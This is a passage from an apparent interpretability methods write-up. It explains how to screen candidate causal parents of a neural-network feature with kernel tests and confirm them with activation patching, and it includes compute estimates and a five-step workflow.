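| Kernel tests with X and Y randomised | X and Y both affect Z, over the inputs and values sampled |
| Non-zero D on one input | On that input, the effect of X depends on Y, for the four combinations tested |

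None of these shows that X and Y are the only parents of Z, or that Z needs them. Joshi and colleagues warn that patching a component may be enough to change behaviour even if the component isn't necessary, since other pathways may have the same effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an example with whole circuits. It extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using inputs with common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found on one kind of input generally worked on the others too. A confirmed collider may likewise be one of several ways to produce the same result.

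Papers often don't distinguish these levels clearly. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The claim "X and Y compute Z" would have this problem if the only evidence for it were a kernel test.

### Screening with kernels, confirming with patches

Interventions need extra runs of the model, so observational methods such as CircuitLasso can be faster, but checking a short list of candidates takes little compute. With 50 candidate parents in one layer, each input needs one unpatched run, 50 runs that change one feature and 1,225 that change a pair, or 127,600 runs for 100 inputs. Conditional co-ablation took 5.7 seconds on a single GPU to ablate GPT-2 Small's 144 heads twice on 48 prompts, and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. At those speeds and with similarly short prompts,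 the 127,600 runs would take about a minute on GPT-2 Small and eight minutes on Llama. Each run also records every later feature, so the same runs can be used for any choice of Z.

Testing all 134 million pairs among 16,384 latents in the same way would take about two months on GPT-2 Small. Kernel tests on that many pairs are also too expensive, so their main use is on a shortlist, where they show whether the dependence occurs in natural text. A reasonable order of work is:

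1. Use weights and attribution to draw up a list of candidate parents, ranked by absolute effects.
2. Run the kernel tests on randomly chosen tokens. Keep the pairs that pass, and also those in which X and Y are too dependent for the test to be informative.
3. On new documents, run the two-by-two test with combinations of values that occur in the data, with normalisation free and then frozen.
4. Randomise X and Y and test whether each affects Z.
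5. Repeat the last two steps on control pairs with individual effects of similar size, to see how often unrelated features appear to interact.

If the kernel test finds a collider but patching X or Y never changes Z, the likely explanation is an unrecorded common cause. Before accepting it, the researcher should repeat the patch with intermediate features fixed, in case two paths cancel. If patching finds an interaction that the kernel test missed, the combination of X and Y values may be too rare in the recorded text, or X and Y may share causes that hide the pattern. Patching with naturally occurring combinations helps distinguish these explanations, because it shows whether the interaction affects Z on inputs the network receives.
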